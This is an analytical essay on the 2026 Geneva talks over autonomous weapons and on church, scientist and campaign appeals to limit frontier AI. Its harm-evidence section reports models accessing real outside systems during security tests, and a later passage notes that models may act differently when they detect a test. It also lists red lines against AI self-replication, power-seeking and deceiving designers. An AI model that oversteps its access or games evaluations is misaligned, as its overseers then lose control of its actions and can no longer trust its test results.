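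Other parts of the old model also do not apply to autonomous weapons. Campaigners against mines could say that a mine will never distinguish a soldier from a child, but a similar claim about software may be out of date in a few years. The mine campaigners also had thousands of survivors who could testify to what mines did. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to seek a requirement that humans stay in control of the use of force, instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

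The contrast with earlier treaties is slightly overstated, because the landmine ban also depends on how a weapon functions. It prohibits a charge that a victim sets off by stepping on it or touching a wire, but a soldier may still fire the same charge by remote control. Governments can therefore ban a way of operating a weapon without banning the weapon. Rosert and Sauer are still right about inspection, because code, unlike a tripwire, is not visible.

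Diplomats and campaigners have moved toward requiring human control of weapons. Stop Killer Robots now describes its aim as law "to ensure human control over force", and the diplomats' rolling text required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. Two governments can usually agree on whether an object is a landmine, but they may disagree about how much control is appropriate when a single operator has ten seconds to check thirty targets.

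### Appeals and votes before the conference

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They called the CCW review conference that November the clearest path to negotiations, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*.

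On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV said that AI "must be 'disarmed'" and urged the states meeting in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He also recalled Pope Francis telling G7 leaders in 2024 that a machine should never decide to take a human life. The Holy See is a member of the CCW, so papal diplomats could make the same argument inside the conference.

Governments had meanwhile voted on the subject every autumn since 2023 in the First Committee, where the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament.

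| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support held up even as the resolutions became more demanding. In 2025 the committee asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October 2026 it called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States had voted for the first resolution in 2023.

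Governments that voted for "an instrument" did not commit themselves to a binding one. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries, about two-thirds of the world's states, in favour of binding rules and about a dozen opposed. Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to start spreading by itself once about a third of states supported it. But the opponents included some of the largest developers of autonomous weapons, and Finnemore and Sikkink would have called those states critical.

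### The conference of November 2026

Governments arrived in Geneva with three plans for the next stage. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the discussions, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft by 2028. The United States wanted five years to work on non-binding guidelines.

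Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. By midweek, 98 states had backed a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was about three-quarters of the CCW's 128 members, if all 98 were members. Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, recorded how the wording changed after that.

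| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
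| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty made most of these concessions to bring in Russia and the United States. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not given instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. At two in the morning Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The talks ended at half past four with a mandate that runs to 2028.

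The loss of "protocol" probably matters more than the fight over "negotiate", which attracted the most attention. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. Leaving out "negotiate" did no harm there because the mandate named a convention as the result. The Geneva mandate names only an instrument, so governments can spend two years on a text and then disagree about whether it should bind them.

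Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it an "empty agreement", and the ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

### Why the United States and Russia refused

Both governments argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official quoted by the state broadcaster RT on the opening day, said that the law already applied fully to autonomous weapons and that Russia saw no need to adapt it. He called for a mandate that reflected every member's position. The consensus rule allows Russia to block any mandate it does not accept.

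The United States made a more detailed case in its 2020 statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, telling the expert group that the technology could help armies comply with the law. A weapon with better sensors might hit a tank and miss the bus beside it. American delegates again refused fixed thresholds of human control that could constrain operations at the March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the military to decide what is appropriate.

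The claim about accuracy is plausible, and campaigners should not assume it is wrong. But the M85 bomblet did well in its makers' tests and much worse in Lebanon. Armies hold nearly all the performance data on autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the weapons work as well in a city as on a test range.

The argument that existing law is enough does not fully settle when a commander is liable. Hinds told NPR that commanders remain responsible for the lawful use of force because nobody can hold a machine accountable, and the United States agrees that commanders are responsible. It is less clear how a court would judge a commander who activated a weapon in good faith and could not have predicted what it attacked. Under existing law, the court would have to decide afterwards whether the commander had been careful enough. The ICRC's first proposed ban would settle this by forbidding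 such a weapon.

Neither government has to win these arguments while it holds a veto. Of the seven conditions, the campaign fully meets only one, since Austria, Brazil and others are ready to lead. It partly meets three: there is some evidence of harm, the object is clear for weapons that target people but not for the rest, and the ICRC has officials' respect but no obvious way to reach the people who decide in Moscow. It does not meet the other three, because the weapon is useful, opponents can block a decision, and no state developing it faces much pressure at home. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, but a government can ignore approval in a survey without consequence.

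The campaign against autonomous weapons most closely resembles the failed effort against cluster munitions in the 1970s. Evidence from Lebanon, the end of the Soviet threat and a forum where no state had a veto all helped the later ban on cluster munitions. Of these, campaigners can hope to reproduce only the forum by their own efforts.

### Inside or outside the CCW

One option is to stay in the CCW until 2028. Russia, the United States and Israel are members, and a protocol they accepted would be worth more than a stricter text they ignored. But the CCW has not adopted a protocol since 2003, and Borrie's warning about weak mandates also applies.

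Governments could instead ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, as they did for the nuclear ban, or hold their own conference, as Canada and Norway did. The seven countries that proposed the one-year deadline could form a core group. Some of the 163 governments that voted in favour in October might not join them, because they voted for talks inside the CCW. Support for the nuclear ban shrank when governments had to vote for talks rather than just endorse a pledge. Some governments near Russia may also hesitate, for the same reasons that led five of them to leave the landmine treaty.

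Without the main producers, a treaty would at first bind mostly states that do not make the most advanced systems. It could still disrupt supply, because drones contain cameras, chips and software from many countries, and a ban on assistance could stop companies in member states from selling parts for prohibited weapons. The treaty could also give the public and the courts a definition to cite. American officials already say that humans must remain responsible, and Bower's account of the landmine ban suggests that critics can sometimes hold an administration to such statements. On mines, that pressure influenced American policy for about three decades before it failed, and it never worked on Russia.

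Compliance would be much harder to check than with mines or cluster munitions. A treaty member can destroy a stockpile in front of witnesses, but it cannot prove that it will never install a software update that makes a weapon autonomous. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute also told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build simple autonomous weapons, which a treaty between states would restrict only through national laws.

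A narrow ban on weapons that target people would be easier to join than a general one, because members could keep their defences against missiles and drones. It would also be easier to explain to the public. But if a drone killed someone in a member state's war, investigators would still need the drone's software records to find out whether a person had approved the strike.

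## What churches, scientists and campaigns now ask of frontier AI

Since 2023, churches, scientists and campaigners have extended their calls for limits from weapons to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, so the appeals address engineers and investors as well as governments.

### Pope Leo's encyclical

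When Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had written about the rights of workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope expected AI to disrupt work and human dignity in a similar way. A year later he devoted his first encyclical, one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching, to AI. He addressed *Magnifica Humanitas* to everyone, not just the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), a sympathetic account by the international relations scholar Maryann Cusimano Love.

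Presenting the text on 25 May 2026, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed", a strong word he said he had chosen deliberately. He recalled the church's long work for nuclear disarmament and argued that any great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. The comparison is not exact, because nuclear disarmament means destroying warheads, whereas Leo does not want to destroy AI, which he thinks can do good in fields such as medicine. He said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. For Leo, disarming AI means freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", a much broader aim than his October appeal about autonomous weapons.

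Leo writes that technology always reflects the people who design, fund, regulate and use it, so engineers, investors, governments and users all have a duty to ask what a system is for. He wants them to share decisions that he believes a small technological elite now makes, even if that slows progress. He illustrates the choice by contrasting the Tower of Babel, built out of pride, with the rebuilding of Jerusalem, in which the whole community took part.

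People can use the call to disarm AI as a standard for judging policies, but a regulator could not enforce it as it stands. The American bishops were more specific in 1983, when they opposed particular kinds of missile. Leo claimed less expertise, but he thought the church could offer wisdom about human beings. "We do not possess technical answers," he said at the presentation, as quoted in USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

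The Vatican had been working on AI for about ten years. Church leaders met privately with executives from Google, LinkedIn and other technology firms in a series called the Minerva Dialogues. In 2020 Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed list of principles such as transparency and impartiality. Pope Francis went further in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024 by asking governments to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI.

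Some people in the industry have welcomed Leo's interest in AI, while others have been scornful. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. When Leo asked AI builders to cultivate moral discernment in November 2025, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking picture, which he later deleted. Olah's presence suggests that at least one leading company is willing to listen to the pope, although a company also gains from appearing beside a pope. There is no clear sign yet that the encyclical has changed what any company or government does.

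### Public statements by scientists

Scientists have mostly relied on short public statements with many signatures, as Linus Pauling did in the campaign against nuclear tests.

| Statement | Date | What it asks for | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best | More than 30,000 signatures |
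| Statement on extinction risk | May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of experts, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Call for red lines | September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do | More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations |
| Statement on superintelligence | October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions hold | At least 71,390 signatures |

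The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter. Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Two months after the letter, the heads of the leading companies did sign the statement on extinction, which included no call to stop any work.

The call for red lines came during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) warned of dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to large-scale disinformation. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that verifies the destruction of chemical weapons, was among the signatories. The organisers wanted limits that inspectors could check and governments would enforce, and they hoped to build on promises that companies had already made. In Seoul in May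 2024, for example, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they would set themselves.

The signatories left governments to decide where the red lines should be. The organisers suggested possibilities, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and banning systems that can copy themselves without permission. Leaving the lines open helped people with different fears sign the same text, but it left the hardest part of the negotiation undone. At the end of November 2026, a month before the deadline, the British prime minister was still calling for an international agreement.

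The Future of Life Institute's second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls on governments to prohibit the development of AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban, which would not cover today's models, would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in", in the wording printed by AI Safety Newsletter.

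The first people to sign were politically diverse. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, also signed. Of the 71,390 signatures counted on the statement's website, 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

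Senators attacked Pauling as partisan, a charge that is hard to make against a coalition this broad. But its members agreed on few details. They did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how to measure public support, or how an inspector could recognise superintelligence before someone had built it. Researchers have since proposed rules that are easier to check, such as a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. The statement gives governments a reason to consider such a cap but does not commit the signatories to supporting one.

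### Chinese and Western researchers in one room

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest thing in AI to the Pugwash conferences. Through them, a small nonprofit called the Safe AI Forum brings together senior researchers from China and the West. They met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, have taken part, as has Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

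In Beijing the participants agreed on five red lines, a year and a half before the public call for them:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
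- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The participants argued that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to prevent a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Their list is more precise than the later public appeals, and developers could at least try to test a model against each item, although there is still much room for disagreement about what "unduly" means.

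Unlike participants in the early Pugwash meetings, those in the dialogues publish joint statements. Outsiders can therefore see what they agree on, but the participants may be less free to explore an idea that their governments dislike. Some of them are well connected. Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise Yao's work as a teacher. The letter is a sign of official respect, but it is not evidence that Yao changed a policy. Historians needed the memoirs and archives of the 1990s to trace what Soviet scientists had told their leaders, and nothing comparable is available for China.

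### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026 scientists and campaigners turned against one company, Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its founders had left OpenAI because they thought the leaders there did not take safety seriously enough, and many safety researchers had regarded Anthropic as an ally.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying in its own interest. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

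*AISN #86*, a newsletter from the organisers, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the heads of several groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, presented this range as a strength, telling Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". The statement contains no policy because people who want a ban and people who want no limits could agree on criticising Anthropic, but not on what a government should do. Not all the signatories are disinterested, since a few have founded or work for other AI businesses.

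The charge about weakened pledges has a verifiable basis, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The usual defence is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones. In June Anthropic proposed that AI companies, itself included, prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). American supporters of the nuclear freeze had likewise asked both superpowers to stop together. Unlike those campaigners, who were not building missiles, Anthropic profits for as long as no coordinated slowdown happens.

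The lobbying charge is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills. One likely example is a 2024 California bill sponsored by the center's sister organisation. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained some, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. The company endorsed a milder California law the following year. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. This record is consistent with Anthropic wanting some regulation but preferring to write it itself.

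An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's general approach in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), saying that Anthropic aims to start a "race to the top on safety", in which competitors must match its precautions. The company had also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It still raised more than $81 billion, a record for a first sale of shares.

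### The campaigns for a pause or a ban

Several organisations now work mainly or partly to stop the development of more powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute is the richest. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation that it valued at about $665 million, far more than the Cluster Munition Coalition ever had. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, relies on volunteers who hold protests and write to politicians. It wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show they are safe. ControlAI, which started in Britain, concentrates on briefing legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

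Experienced organisers from other causes are getting involved. Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu, who helped found the climate campaign 350.org, signed the statement against Anthropic. Aroneanu now runs an organisation called Irreplaceable.

The protests are still tiny compared with those against nuclear weapons. Nolan reported that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, one of the protesters, may have had more influence than the crowd. He had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. His post spread widely, and within days the heads of frontier AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This changed what companies said, but there is no evidence so far that any of them trained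 a model more slowly because of it.

None of these groups can point to a law that pauses or bans frontier AI. The legal changes that campaigners can claim a share in are more modest:

- In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. AI safety groups had lobbied against the ban, but so had child-protection groups and state officials from both parties.
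- In September 2025 California adopted the law that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The youth-led group Encode was one of its sponsors, and Encode does not campaign for a general pause.

Campaigners have also tried to hold companies to their own promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, coordinated by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The same kind of argument trapped British ministers over cluster munitions, but it works only while the promise stands, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise much more easily than a state can leave a treaty. Anthropic, for example, dropped a commitment to pause when it changed its policy in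 February.

### What the Red Cross has left alone

The ICRC has been far more cautious in what it asks of frontier AI than in what it asks of autonomous weapons. Its published positions on AI concern armed conflict. Besides weapons, they cover software that advises commanders on whom to attack, cyber operations against hospitals and power supplies, and false information that endangers civilians. The ICRC wants people, not software, to make the legal judgements that the laws of war require. It has also set rules for its own use of AI in humanitarian work, where a data leak could expose refugees or prisoners.

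Some of these concerns apply to general-purpose models, because an army can use the same model to summarise reports and to suggest targets. But the ICRC addresses the use of a model in war, not the model itself, and it has not joined the calls to prohibit superintelligence or pause training. This is because states gave it a mandate for armed conflict, and because its credibility comes from experience. It could rely on surgeons for evidence about mines and on eye doctors for evidence about lasers, but it has no comparable experience of an AI system escaping human control.

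### The Manchester Compact and the great powers

The most ambitious recent proposal from a government came from Britain. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

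- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

This is much less than the superintelligence statement calls for. Developers could keep building more capable systems, including ones that improve themselves, as long as people remained in control. How strict the compact would be depends on what counts as control. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

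Burnham said that talking to the institute and the heads of AI companies had convinced him that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days earlier. A recent attack on the government department that pays benefits, which he suspected had involved AI, added to the urgency. He did not credit the pope or any campaign. ControlAI's work in Parliament may have made the subject more familiar to British politicians, but the government's own experts and the companies had more direct access to him.

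Burnham's proposal also marks a change in British policy. In February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration that about 60 countries supported at an AI summit in Paris. British officials said the text did too little to clarify global governance or address national security.

The United States has opposed international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration's priority was winning a technological race with China. Love wrote in July 2026 that the American government had largely given up any role in setting safeguards.

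China's official statements are closer to the appeals. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and a safety framework issued in September 2025 listed loss of control among the risks. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But China has made AI central to its plans for economic growth, and it wants the organisation to spread the technology as well as govern it. Its support for human control in principle has not committed it to stop training any particular model.

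The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement, not a treaty, and neither country gave up anything its armed forces were known to want.

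## Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI

Most appeals about frontier AI ask for far more than Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024. Their chances of success depend partly on how closely AI resembles the weapons that states have limited before. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many civilian uses, that software is hard to detect and that private companies build AI. Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where AI and nuclear weapons differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

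Some earlier work was cautiously hopeful. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, Maas (2019) argued that norms can slow the spread of military AI and that organised groups of experts can prompt arms control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy. They found that governments will seriously consider radical schemes when a technology frightens them enough, but that their support can be cynical and brief.

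*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares cases from the medieval crossbow to cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth concluded that states want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and that a limit can work when it is clear, few states need to join, and they can comply and check on one another. Like the seven conditions, theirs cover harm, clarity and utility, but they put more weight on verification and very little on who argues for the limit. They think armies at war hold back because they fear reprisals, not disapproval.

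Chesterman (2026) raises a newer objection in *Architecture Without an Architect*. Reviewing a 2025 book by Maas, Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" and asks why the governments and companies that hold the power would do what "we" need.

### Harm that outsiders can check

Campaigners have better evidence of harm than they had in 2023, most of it about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at breaking into software. Between July and September the company disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had increased markedly since September.

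The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, but according to Chesterman, concern about hacking has already led it to arrange for officials to examine frontier models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, however, and the tests are classified, so outsiders cannot check the results.

The evidence supports testing and better security more than it supports a ban on powerful models. The Cyber Security Centre said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A large-scale loss of human control is still a forecast. Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out that accidents with AI can seem subtle or fantastic, whereas the world had seen what atomic bombs did to cities. A forecast was enough to get blinding lasers banned, but eye doctors broadly agreed about the injury the lasers would cause.

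### What a treaty would limit

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to protein prediction, chess programs and machine translation. Scharre and Lamberth thought that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas", and compared it to nineteenth-century states promising not to industrialise. Frontier AI is a narrower category, and negotiators could define it by the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities or its uses.

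Computing power is the easiest to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose a treaty capped training at 10²⁶ operations and the amount needed for a given ability halved every year. After three years, developers could reach the ability the cap was meant to prevent with an eighth of the permitted computing. They could also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or give a finished model more time to reason. Governments would therefore have to renegotiate the cap regularly to lower it.

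A limit on capabilities would be closer to what people fear. Maas now favours this approach over banning particular techniques, which have many harmless uses. The researchers who met in Beijing in 2024 also took this approach, for example in their red line on cyberattacks. But a model that can find flaws to repair them can usually find flaws to exploit too. A developer could also test its model half-heartedly, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

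Limits on use forbid particular uses of AI models but not the models themselves. States have regulated submarines and aircraft in a similar way, without giving up engines. But Scharre and Lamberth found that rules allowing a weapon only in some circumstances did badly in war. States agreed to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, then broke both limits. A user could evade a rule on AI even more easily, by giving an existing model a new task.

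Each definition has a different weakness, so negotiators would probably have to combine them. For example, a computing threshold could determine which models need to be examined, and a capability test could determine what happens next. Such a rule would be workable, but much harder to explain to the public than a ban on landmines.

### A technology that nearly everyone wants

Low utility is the condition that frontier AI most obviously fails. Companies use the same models to write software, study drugs and answer customers, and armed forces use them to process intelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons have diminishing returns once a state is sure it can retaliate. They see no comparable point at which more capable AI would no longer be worth having.

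The church has tried before to restrain a technology this useful. In 1139 a council under Pope Innocent II forbade using the crossbow against Christians, but Scharre and Lamberth recount that it was in widespread use by the end of the century. They contrast this with Japan, which largely set firearms aside for about 250 years. From 1607 the government gathered the gunsmiths in one city, paid them salaries and ordered few guns. But Japan had just ended a long civil war and had no serious rival until American warships arrived in 1853. Neither the United States nor China is in that position today.

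The best argument on the other side is that nobody needs to give up all AI. A government that believed developers could not control a system much more capable than people would have little use for one, and weaker models could do most of the same work. Armies gave up blinding lasers, which were a small part of military laser technology, and kept the rest. However, the argument depends on persuading officials that control would fail. A government that expects its engineers to solve the problem will expect to gain an obedient system that its rivals lack.

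In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to think that society might lose less from a slower pace than companies suggest. They expect organisations, regulation and habit to limit how quickly society benefits from new capabilities. A drug discovered by AI still has to go through clinical trials, for instance. But they do not recommend a general slowdown. They accept that delay can provide extra time, and warn that protecting existing arrangements for their own sake blocks progress.

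### Experts with a stake, and experts who disagree

AI scientists have better access to governments than Szilard had in 1945. British ministers consult them, Chinese leaders honour some of them, and the heads of AI companies can telephone a prime minister. Zaidi and Dafoe found that technical experts had considerable power to shape proposals for international control of atomic energy after the war, though opponents called them politically naive. Robert Oppenheimer, for example, led the consultants who drafted the first detailed American plan.

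Many of today's best-informed experts, however, work for the companies whose products they assess, and some own shares in them, whereas the ICRC's eye doctors did not sell lasers. A company scientist who warns about AI may be speaking against personal interest, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, or may be advertising how powerful the product is, and listeners often cannot tell which. Academics and retired researchers are more independent but have less access to unreleased models.

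Experts also disagree about the basic problem. Kapoor and colleagues describe a group that expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle in society. It includes many company heads and some of the industry's fiercest critics. Those critics therefore focus on slowing the technology down. Others treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly, so they belong to neither group. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They now want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI that remains widely available.

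Part of this dispute can be tested. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have begun to test it. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by frontier systems, although AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose answers a computer can check. They plan to repeat the trials with better models. If reviewers accept the later papers, experts may disagree less. Until then, an official can choose the scientists whose advice suits existing policy, as Stimson did in 1945.

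### Governments that could lead, and those that could block

Several governments have shown some willingness to lead. Britain has proposed its Manchester Compact, the European Union has passed a law, and China wants a new world organisation. But leadership counts for less with AI than it did with mines, when Canada and Norway renounced weapons that their own armies owned. Most states have no frontier developer, so they would give up nothing by promising not to build superintelligence, and the promise would have no effect.

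Most states have also had little part in making the rules so far. Chesterman, principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, cites its 2024 estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the main international initiatives and that a hundred countries had joined none.

A few governments have leverage through the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a small number of firms in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. The United States has the most, and in 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the American equipment used to make them. Scharre and Lamberth warn that such controls can backfire, because a country that loses access has more reason to build its own chip industry.

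No forum can produce an effective ban on superintelligence without the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the Manchester Compact. Løvold reported that Russia and the United States kept the same power to block an agreement on autonomous weapons in November. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt a treaty without their support, but a superintelligence ban that didn't cover American and Chinese developers would have the same problem as the nuclear ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

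The small number of leading developers may still be an advantage. Scharre and Lamberth found that agreements are easier when few states have to take part. The Soviet Union and the United States made very complicated treaties work, partly because only two parties had to agree.

Those two countries had failed at a more ambitious scheme in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations that June, an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan. One analysis that Hatz summarises concludes that Moscow saw the American plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not find an AI plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

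Campaigners and other writers draw different lessons from this failure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* suggests designing agreements that make it politically easier for governments to give up some sovereignty. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be more realistic than a single powerful monopoly. History supports the second view, since states did settle for partial measures on nuclear energy, beginning with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. However, those measures did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

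### Pressure at home in two political systems

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But the nuclear freeze was also popular, and it did not stop any missile programme. Public opinion affects policy only when politicians expect people to vote, donate or organise on the issue. The small crowd outside Anthropic's offices in November gave them little reason to expect that.

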